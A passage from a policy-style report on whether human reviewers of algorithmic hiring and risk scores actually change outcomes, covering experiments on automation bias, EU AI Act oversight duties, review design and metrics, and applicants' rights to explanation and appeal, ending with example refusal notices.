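The professionals had also stated their own preferences beforehand, and these influenced their choices about as much with either system as with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair system to suit themselves. The researchers had feared a worse outcome, in which prejudiced reviewers would use unbiased scores as a baseline to discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of it.

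The professionals relied little on the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. But even weak influence can reverse a bias. Suppose recruiters deciding alone would choose the man in 45 out of 100 mixed pairs, and the system recommends him in 80. If they take the system's advice a fifth of the time and otherwise decide as before, they will choose the man in 52 pairs (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 45).

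Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and the low reliance makes it hard to apply the result to an office where recruiters confirm nearly every mark. The generic system also scored higher for accuracy, about 91 per cent against 85 in hiring, so participants who cared only about performance had some reason to prefer it, although the researchers had no separate data to check those scores on. In follow-up interviews and workshops, which involved 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. The Commission's own summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), calls human oversight alone "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

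An American experiment found much stronger reliance. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online up to four hiring scenarios each. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read a job description and five CVs and choose three men to interview. Two white applicants and two from another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) had equally good CVs. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, to test whether participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were, and based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked CVs. They analysed 1,526 scenarios after removing those in which people chose the unqualified applicant or the recommendations contained an error.

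The table shows how often the simulated system favoured white applicants and how often people then chose more white applicants than others, as estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: system | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
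| Moderate bias for white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Extreme bias for white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Extreme bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the system's bias was moderate, people reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted a little when it was extreme. Even people who rated the recommendations as low quality were influenced by them. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white applicants when the system always recommended non-white applicants.

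Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing made choices that were about 13 per cent less stereotyped, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that she does not want to put all the responsibility on people who use AI, because the scientists who build these systems know the risks.

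The experiment made it unusually easy to follow a biased recommendation, because all four serious applicants were equally good and participants did not have to turn down a better candidate. Recruiters might resist more if they could see that the rejected person was more qualified. But real shortlists often contain several people of similar merit, and bias in choosing among them is visible only in the totals across many decisions.

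### Which errors reviewers correct

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that reviewers were less likely to change recommendations with large errors than those with small ones. Review would still be useful if it missed only the small errors. The study's 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted 20 American pupils' results in a maths test from short profiles. For each pupil, they received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources were almost equally accurate. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became the final answer. The other 184 could change it, and did so 63 per cent of the time.

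Participants' changes made the answers slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile points when nobody could intervene and 18.0 when people could. Participants changed 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60 per cent of those that were wrong by 26 points or more. When they did change a badly wrong recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 points on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. They also made smaller changes to the model's recommendations than to the human ones, although the two were nearly identical.

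The loss of accuracy is small, and the experiment did not measure discrimination. Large errors may have got through because participants saw the same profile that the model used, so they could not tell from the screen if a pupil had done far better than the profile suggested. The bookkeeper's recruiter is worse off than the participants, because the recruiter has less information than the software, which processed her CV.

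Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and the tool scores the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises this finding from a 2020 study co-written by Chouldechova.

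The second study, by Cheng and colleagues in 2022, compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. The tool alone would have left a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the workers narrowed it to 9 per cent. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because it does not show which children were in danger. The 2020 finding is more persuasive evidence of better decisions, because it shows that workers could to some extent tell wrong scores from right ones.

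### Judges and admissions officers

Judges in the United States often override risk scores, with very different effects. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges making pretrial release decisions received a recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not others. When they received the recommendation, they followed it 70 per cent of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the other cases, for either sex or any racial group. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of influence, because a judge who agrees with a tool might have made the same decision without it.

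Other studies found that judges added bias of their own. After Kentucky introduced default bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges imposed harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to the summary by Lee and colleagues. In Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were more lenient than the tool towards young defendants. They also departed from its advice in ways that correlated with longer sentences for Black defendants, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. The scores' influence in Virginia declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were growing dependent on them.

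A study of 62 judges, also covered in the review, found that a minority made better release decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Extra information seems to have helped only the judges who recognised which parts mattered, though the sample is small.

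Admissions officers at a selective American university made nearly the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions round. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score raised these applicants' chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

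That rules out a large effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter to applicants. Only about 4 per cent of this group were admitted, and the data are compatible with an increase of roughly one percentage point, or about a quarter more admissions. The experiment also did not test whether officers catch bias. Both models were trained on the university's past decisions, so they could share any bias in those decisions, and officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result.

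### Why the results point both ways

Automation bias is the explanation that best fits the Washington hiring study. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green gives the example of London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition and judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

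Prison staff in Catalonia who use a tool called RisCanvi may show the same tendency. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with the tool 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of its warnings prove right. The agreement rate also covers prisoners whom the tool rates as low risk, often correctly, so it does not show how many false warnings the staff accept. But agreeing is easy, because staff see the tool's assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording a judgment of their own.

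The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. In early experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often stopped using it, even when it outperformed the human alternative. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their result as aversion because the professionals so often went against the system. Aversion offers little protection against discrimination, since a person who distrusts all algorithms will discard fair advice along with biased advice.

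People also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, which can make a fair system produce unfair results. Suppose a system recommends 50 out of 100 men and 50 out of 100 equally suitable women. Recruiters then accept 10 of the rejected men and 2 of the rejected women, and reject 2 of the recommended men and 6 of the recommended women. That leaves 58 men and 46 women, an impact ratio of 0.79. The recruiters have overridden one recommendation in ten, and someone who counted only the overrides might take that as a sign of healthy independence.

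The balance between these tendencies can shift as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials accounted for this. They separate the immediate effect of first seeing a system's advice from the habituation effect, the further change after repeated use. The overall effect is the sum of the two. If a tool improves recruiters' decisions by 3 percentage points on the first day, and growing reliance later worsens them by 5 points, the overall effect is a 2-point decline, but a one-day trial would show a benefit.

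Reviewers can also become more sceptical, as the Virginia judges apparently did, or learn when to trust a tool. The Joint Research Centre's participants made 12 choices each and the Zurich participants 20, while each of the employer's five recruiters confirms 2,000 marks a week. Neither experiment can show how months of that work affect a person's attention.

### When review has helped

Reviewers succeeded most clearly when they had relevant information that the system lacked. The child welfare workers could compare the score with a report about the particular family. Lee and colleagues report an estimate from a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University that roughly two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm. The Zurich participants, who had only the information the model had, slightly reduced its accuracy.

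How reviewers use the score also seems to matter. The admissions officers used theirs as a rough guide to where to spend their attention. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and did not admit or eliminate anyone on the score alone. A mark of "not recommended", by contrast, gives the reviewer a proposed outcome to find a reason against. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision, and employers can build that step into their review process.

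Feedback probably helps as well. In one laboratory study, lay people predicted reoffending relatively well when they were told after each answer whether they were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that accuracy was considerably lower in studies without immediate feedback. Recruiters get no such feedback on the people they reject.

Professional experience is a less reliable safeguard, because the Kentucky judges and the hiring professionals in Italy and Germany had it too, not just the child welfare workers. Authority to override is not enough either, since people in almost all of these studies had it.

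None of the field studies varied these conditions one at a time, so they cannot show which condition made the difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own result, and warn that reviewers may behave differently where a score is closely tied to the decision. The two are very closely tied in the employer's process, where recruiters confirm marks without reading the CVs.

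## Designing a human review that can change the outcome

An employer that wants its recruiters to do more than confirm the software's scores has to decide which applications they read, when they see the score, what else the screen shows, and what happens to a recruiter who disagrees with the software. EU law splits responsibility for effective oversight between the vendor and the employer, but leaves most of these design decisions to them.

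### What the AI Act requires of each side

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a vendor of ranking software can easily foresee that busy recruiters will reject applicants on the score alone.

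The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must let reviewers do five things:

| Clause of Article 14(4) | What reviewers must be able to do | Example for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The vendor tells recruiters which kinds of CV it scores badly |
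| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Instructions and screen design counter the habit of confirming marks |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Recruiters know what 61 points means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A recruiter can move the bookkeeper to the interview list |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The employer can halt a batch before any refusals go out |

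The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. It does not require a second reviewer for decisions on jobs, loans and benefits. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties as deployer. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but may otherwise organise the work as it likes. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think that it presents a risk to people's rights or safety, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports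 that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, but a chart does not show whether the recruiter has time to read a CV.

### The duty to keep reviewers aware

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find the duty in clause (b) hard to enforce because it binds the provider, while the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. For example, the vendor designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer sets the workload. They argue that deployers must also counter automation bias as far as they control its causes, because Article 26 requires competent, trained and supported reviewers. This reading is sensible, but no court has had to rule on it because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

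Awareness is also a state of mind, which makes it hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor can't meet its duty just by displaying a warning about over-reliance, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a single bad decision could be an ordinary mistake, so a regulator would need many decisions, or an experiment, to show that the warning had failed. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert witnesses are the most practical source of proof for now. An expert could examine what reviewers were told and check the time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

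Even an expert reviewer has to know what the right decision would have been. In one example, a vendor promises an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group, and the system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would have closed the gap, and a reviewer may still consider the selection fair. The vendor's threshold also does not bind anyone applying EU discrimination law.

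Technical standards may eventually specify what providers have to do. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026. Until the rest are published, employers have to rely on research and regulators' advice.

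Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias can go too far, so that reviewers distrust the system and overturn good decisions.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of the errors, which leaves 20, but they also wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 47.5 new errors. The total rises from 50 to about 68, even though the reviewers corrected most of the system's mistakes.

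If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if:

w < c × e ÷ (1 − e)

The limit here is 0.6 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2 per cent. It falls as the system becomes more accurate. If the system erred in 1 per cent of cases, the same reviewers would have to keep wrongful overrides below about 0.6 per cent.

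This calculation counts every error equally, but an employer may not want to. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals, and 50 of the rejected people were suitable. A missed error then means that a suitable person loses the chance of a job, while a wrongful override means that the employer holds an unnecessary interview. If the employer considers the lost chance three times as bad as the unnecessary interview, the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent, and the reviewers in the example do more good than harm.

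### Which cases a person sees

Having a person properly review every case is the safest choice legally, at least in the UK. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 study of recruitment, describes an employer whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The employer trained its hiring manager to review all the scores, but the manager looks mainly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals that the ICO cites, 37 per cent automated rejections entirely.

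Requiring people to review every decision can also leave them too little time to review any of them well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to check 82 AI-graded student answers in 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing their grade with the AI's. They later said that this was inefficient and the goal was unachievable, and several found the task frustrating or boring. Some proposed checking answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and others wanted to look for students whom it had wrongly failed. The choice affects which students benefit, because checking only answers with full marks can lower grades but not raise them.

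If the errors cluster, reviewers can do more good by reading fewer files. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are among the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If reviewers read only those cases, they correct 18 errors and introduce 8.5 new ones, so the total falls to about 41. They also have five times as long for each file. The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence score and pass unclear cases to a person, such as a benefit claim with conflicting income records.

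This approach fails when a score is far from the cut-off but wrong. The bookkeeper's score of 61 was 14 points below the cut-off, so a rule that sent scores between 70 and 80 to a recruiter would miss her. If a penalty for career breaks pushed her score that low, the bias also kept a recruiter from reviewing her application.

A random sample of the remaining cases can reveal such errors because selection does not depend on the score. In the example, 200 files drawn from the other 800 would contain about five of the 20 remaining errors, so a pattern might take weeks to emerge. The EDPS points out that reviewers usually see a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and that a sample does not help people outside it. An employer can fix the delay by holding back a week's refusals until recruiters have read the sample.

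Another option is to review all the refusals and let the favourable decisions through unreviewed. This works well when refusals are rare. A benefits agency that flags 3 per cent of claims can have an official read every flagged file before payments stop. The employer rejects about 9,500 of its 10,000 applicants, so reviewing every rejection would be nearly the same as reviewing every applicant.

The employer would probably use its limited time best by reviewing the uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest. The ICO expressly leaves that choice to employers, but in the UK they must then treat any refusal that nobody reviewed as automated and give the applicant the legal safeguards.

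### Before or after the score

The EDPS suggests that, when time allows, reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the same advice for countering automation bias.

Recording reviewers' judgments both before and after they see the scores also makes the system's influence measurable. Suppose recruiters would interview 40 of 100 women before seeing the scores and 30 afterwards, but 40 of 100 men both times. The employer then knows that the scores caused the gap, not the recruiters' first impressions.

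The main drawback of having reviewers decide before they see the score is the time it takes, because they have to read every application. Their first judgment will also reflect their own prejudices, and some may defend it out of pride even when the system is right. The evidence for deciding first is weaker than the advice suggests. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists became much less accurate when an AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms, but the experiment didn't test whether deciding first would help. The laboratory experiments that Green cites do support it. An employer can test it on its own staff by hiding the score at first in a random half of the files and comparing the results.

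### What the screen shows

The recruiter needs at least the CV, the facts the software extracted from it, and the main reasons for the score. In the ICO's example of genuine review, a recruiter weighs the scores and profiles against the candidates' responses and can also see other material, such as CVs. Material the system never processed, such as a covering letter, is especially useful.

Explanations can help or mislead, depending on how specific they are. "Four-year employment gap: minus 12 points" would show the recruiter what to question in the bookkeeper's score. "Limited recent experience" describes the same penalty but sounds like a good reason to reject her. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Other studies it cites found that explanations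 reduced over-reliance in some conditions and increased it in others. The EDPS still recommends explanations, along with models simple enough for people to follow, but an employer cannot assume that explanations will improve its recruiters' decisions.

The design of the review screen also affects decisions. The EDPS warns that even colours can push a reviewer to accept a recommendation too hastily. Tired recruiters will tend to confirm a recommendation if confirming takes one click and overriding takes six.

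In the marking workshops, participants designed their own screens on paper and wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence and group the borderline cases. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because, with the buttons there, they went back to marking everything. Leaving them out may suit someone who oversees the system as a whole, but an employer that has to show that someone really reviewed each refusal would lose its record of who considered what. Some participants wanted a humanlike chatbot or a cartoon penguin for company, and Faas and colleagues warn that such features may encourage over-reliance.

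The researchers turned these ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, including varied work, feedback and a clear role. The points draw on an established theory of job design, but the researchers did not measure whether the new screens helped people find more errors.

### Authority, training and reasons

A reviewer can have the formal power to override an automated decision but be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare debts, targets rewarded staff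 for the number of notices they issued, and many notices went out without proper checks.

An employer should not include overrides in performance targets or require a manager's permission for each one. Earlier ICO advice, as summarised by the legal blog Data Protection Report, was that reviewers must feel confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, adds that reviewers should have manageable caseloads, be independent and be able to influence senior decisions. These recommendations are based on how reviews fail, and the toolkit reports no trials of them.

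Training has somewhat better support. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. To apply this, the employer would have recruiters work through applications the software is known to have scored wrongly, including some with career breaks. The EDPS also recommends teaching reviewers how the system works, which mistakes do the most harm, and what criteria to apply when there is no objectively right answer.

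The ICO advises keeping a log of overrides with the reasons, which helps the employer find faults in the software and spot a reviewer who overrides badly. But if reviewers have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing with the software takes less work. Darapaneni and colleagues would require a documented reason for both, though they do not test the idea. With thousands of refusals a week, recruiters would soon be copying the same phrases. The employer could instead ask for a short reason code on every decision and a written explanation for a small random sample, whether or not the recruiter agreed with the software.

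The EDPS also describes the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. If an override in the earlier example takes effect only when two reviewers independently choose it, they catch 36 per cent of the errors (0.6 × 0.6), or 18, and wrongly overturn only 0.25 per cent of correct decisions, or about two. The total number of errors falls from 50 to about 34, and the second reviewer needs to read only the 78 or so files the first chose to overturn.

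Real reviewers will do worse than this, because a misleading CV can fool both of them. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the total stays at 68. The second reviewer is less likely to simply defer if the first decision is hidden and the overturned files are mixed with some that the first reviewer confirmed. The check should cover some confirmations anyway, because otherwise overriding will again be the only choice that creates extra work.

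### Measuring whether review works

The most direct way to test reviewers is to add cases with known wrong answers to their queue and count how many they catch. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends the method for keeping reviewers alert. The ICO suggests a similar method, which it calls mystery shopping.

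A recruiter's task has fewer clear answers than an X-ray screener's, so the employer could have several experienced recruiters judge old applications without seeing the scores, and keep those on which they all agree. It could then mark some of the clearly suitable ones "not recommended" and change the names and dates. The planted errors should be about as subtle and rare as real ones, because reviewers who see an obvious mistake every hour will search harder than usual.

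If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent range for their true catch rate is:

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100)

With 100 planted cases, the range for the recruiters' true catch rate is roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 370 cases. Each of the five recruiters would review only 20 of the 100 cases, and one who catches 12 could have a true rate anywhere between about 40 and 80 per cent. The employer should use such a small test to judge the process, not to rank its staff.

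It also needs cases that the system got right, because wrongful overrides determined the result of the error calculation. If reviewers overturn 5 of 100 such cases, their true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so 100 cases are too few to show whether it is above or below the limit of 3.2 per cent. Distinguishing a rate of 5 per cent from that limit takes about 560 cases.

Override rates take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. The EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If a system is wrong in one case in twenty, a perfect reviewer will also agree with it 95 per cent of the time. The reviewers who raised the number of errors from 50 to 68 agreed less often, in about 92 per cent of cases.

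Override rates are more informative when the employer splits them by group and by whether recruiters overturned a refusal or cancelled a recommendation. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, recruiters overturned 20 per cent of refusals for men and 4 per cent for women, and cancelled 4 per cent of recommendations for men and 12 per cent for women. The overall override rates, 12 per cent for men and 8 per cent for women, do not show this difference. The employer should then compare men and women with similar scores, in case the rejected men were simply closer to the cut-off.

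To compare recruiters, an organisation has to distribute the files among them at random. Otherwise a recruiter who handles the difficult vacancies may look careless or biased.

Time per case is better evidence that a review did not happen than that it was done well. A 700-word CV takes about three minutes to read, so a recruiter who confirms a refusal after ten seconds cannot have read it in full. But a file may stay open for ten minutes only because the recruiter was doing something else.

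The employer can also give the same files to two recruiters separately and see how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance. If each recruiter overturns 10 per cent of refusals at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of files (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the recruiters agree on 88 per cent, kappa is only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A low value suggests that the result depends heavily on who reviews the file, and that the recruiters need clearer criteria. Recruiters who share a prejudice can still produce a high value.

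### Signs of rubber-stamping and biased overriding

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the employer should check before drawing conclusions.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer confirms nearly everything | Rubber-stamping | Whether the reviewer also confirms planted errors |
| Decisions take less time than reading the file would | Rubber-stamping | Whether the reviewer opened the CV at all |
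| Reviewers open high scorers' files and skip the rest | Rubber-stamping of refusals | File access by score |
| Reasons repeat the system's wording | Rubber-stamping | A sample of written explanations |
| Overrides dry up when the queue is long | Too little time | Catch rates in busy and quiet weeks |
| Reviewers rescue one group's refusals more often | Biased overriding | Rates among people with similar scores |
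| The same planted CV fares worse under a woman's name | Biased overriding | Whether the sample is large enough |
| One reviewer's overrides differ sharply from colleagues' | Bias, or better judgment | A blind second reading |

In the test with names, the employer gives some recruiters a wrongly rejected CV under a man's name and others the same CV under a woman's. If recruiters catch the error 60 per cent of the time with the man's name and 45 per cent with the woman's, the employer needs about 170 readings of each version to detect the difference reliably.

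When a check confirms the problem, retraining the recruiter does not help the people already rejected. The ICO advises deployers to have a process for re-reviewing decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable, and to keep a fallback, such as fully manual review, in case the system is at fault. Both depend on the employer having kept the files, the scores and the reviewers' decisions.

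## Explaining, appealing and putting right a decision

Once the refusal has gone out, the bookkeeper has to start any further review herself. She first needs to learn that software scored her and why the score was low. Then she can check the data, have mistakes corrected and ask a person to look again. If the employer won't change its decision, she needs to be able to appeal to an outside body and get a worthwhile remedy if she wins.

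### Rights at each step

The table lists the main duties. It includes American credit law because US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, much longer than employers in any country have.

| Step | EU | UK | Colorado | US credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The employer discloses solely automated decisions when it collects data | The employer gives information about each solely automated decision | General notice before use, personal notice within 30 days of a refusal | Normally within 30 days of a complete application |
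| Reasons | On request, under GDPR Article 15 or AI Act Article 86 | As part of that information, and on request | The software's role in the decision | Specific main reasons, or how to request them |
| Access to data | Copy on request, normally within a month | Much the same | Instructions for requesting it | The credit score used, and a free credit report |
| Correction | Inaccurate data | Inaccurate data | Inaccurate data, but not scores or opinions | The credit bureau investigates, usually within 30 days |
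| Second look | Human intervention, a chance to state one's case and to contest | The same three safeguards | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | No general right |
| Outside appeal | Privacy regulator or court | ICO or court | Complaint to the attorney general | Regulator or court |
| Remedy | Correction, compensation | Correction, compensation | Penalties for the employer; damages only under other laws | Correction, damages |

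Some of these rights do not apply if a human makes the decision. The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic, and human review under Article 22(3), only for solely automated decisions. If a recruiter properly reads the bookkeeper's CV before deciding, the bookkeeper has neither right, but she could still request her data, including the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers decisions that a person bases on a high-risk system's output. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements, as quoted by the law firm Covington. The bookkeeper probably cannot use Article 86 before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

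In Colorado, the employer can meet the first notice duty with a prominent link next to the application form. The personal notice is harder because the employer must decide which refusals the software influenced. The state's October 2026 draft rules would presume influence if the decision-maker saw the software's output and made a decision that matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, whereas the applicant cannot know what the recruiter was thinking.

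Outside enforcement in Colorado looks limited. Under the Colorado General Assembly's statute, only the attorney general can enforce the new rights. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

California goes further on appeals but exempts some hiring tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses there must let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. The exemption covers hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job and do so without unlawful discrimination. An applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore have to prove it before she can raise it in an appeal.

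### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on what an explanation must contain. Its SCHUFA judgment had left open how much a scoring company must explain, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

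An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, and the ruling became final. The company provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it thought the company had done its duty. CK went to a second court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to hand over the formula, CK's data, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

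The second court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complicated.

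The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The suggestion concerns one kind of profiling, and the national court still has to decide whether such an explanation is enough in the case before it.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to withhold a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Covington, whose lawyers represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case, reads the judgment as not requiring companies to disclose the algorithm itself to applicants.

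An explanation of how different data would change the result suits the bookkeeper well, but the employer can choose which change to show. Suppose the software deducted 12 points for her career break and 6 because she has no current bookkeeping certificate. Without the deduction for the break she would have had 73 points, two short of the cut-off. Without either deduction she would have had 79. The employer might instead tell her that an accounting degree would have raised her score to 76. That could be true, but she would never learn about the deduction for her career break.

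A fair explanation therefore starts with the largest deductions and shows whether removing each one would have been enough for approval. It must also be true, which the applicant can rarely check herself. CK received a plausible explanation that did not match the refusal, and more than five years passed between the first ruling in her favour and the CJEU's answer.

### A bad and a good refusal notice

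The bookkeeper's refusal from Denver might read like this:

> Thank you for your interest in our company. After careful consideration, we have decided not to take your application further because your profile did not meet our internal requirements. Because of the large number of applications, we cannot offer individual feedback. We wish you every success.

"Careful consideration" is untrue if the recruiter had 72 seconds and no CV, and "internal requirements" gives the applicant nothing to contest. American credit rules have long treated a reference to internal standards as an insufficient explanation. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the state's first draft, from August, borrows this position in almost the same words.

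A better notice would be:

> On 15 January 2027 we decided not to interview you for the bookkeeper vacancy in Denver. Ranking software from Example Systems (version 4.2) compared your CV with those of earlier applicants and gave it 61 points out of 100. We interview people with 75 or more. A recruiter saw your score and confirmed the refusal without reading your CV. The largest deductions were for four years without paid work (12 points) and no current bookkeeping certificate (6 points). Without the first deduction you would have had 73 points, and without both, 79. The software used only the job titles, dates, qualifications and postcode in your CV. You can see this data and correct mistakes through the link below. You can use the same link to ask for a new decision by someone who had no part in this one. That person will read your whole application and anything you add. We will confirm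 your request within 10 days and answer within 45. We are keeping an interview place open until we answer. You can also complain to the Colorado attorney general.

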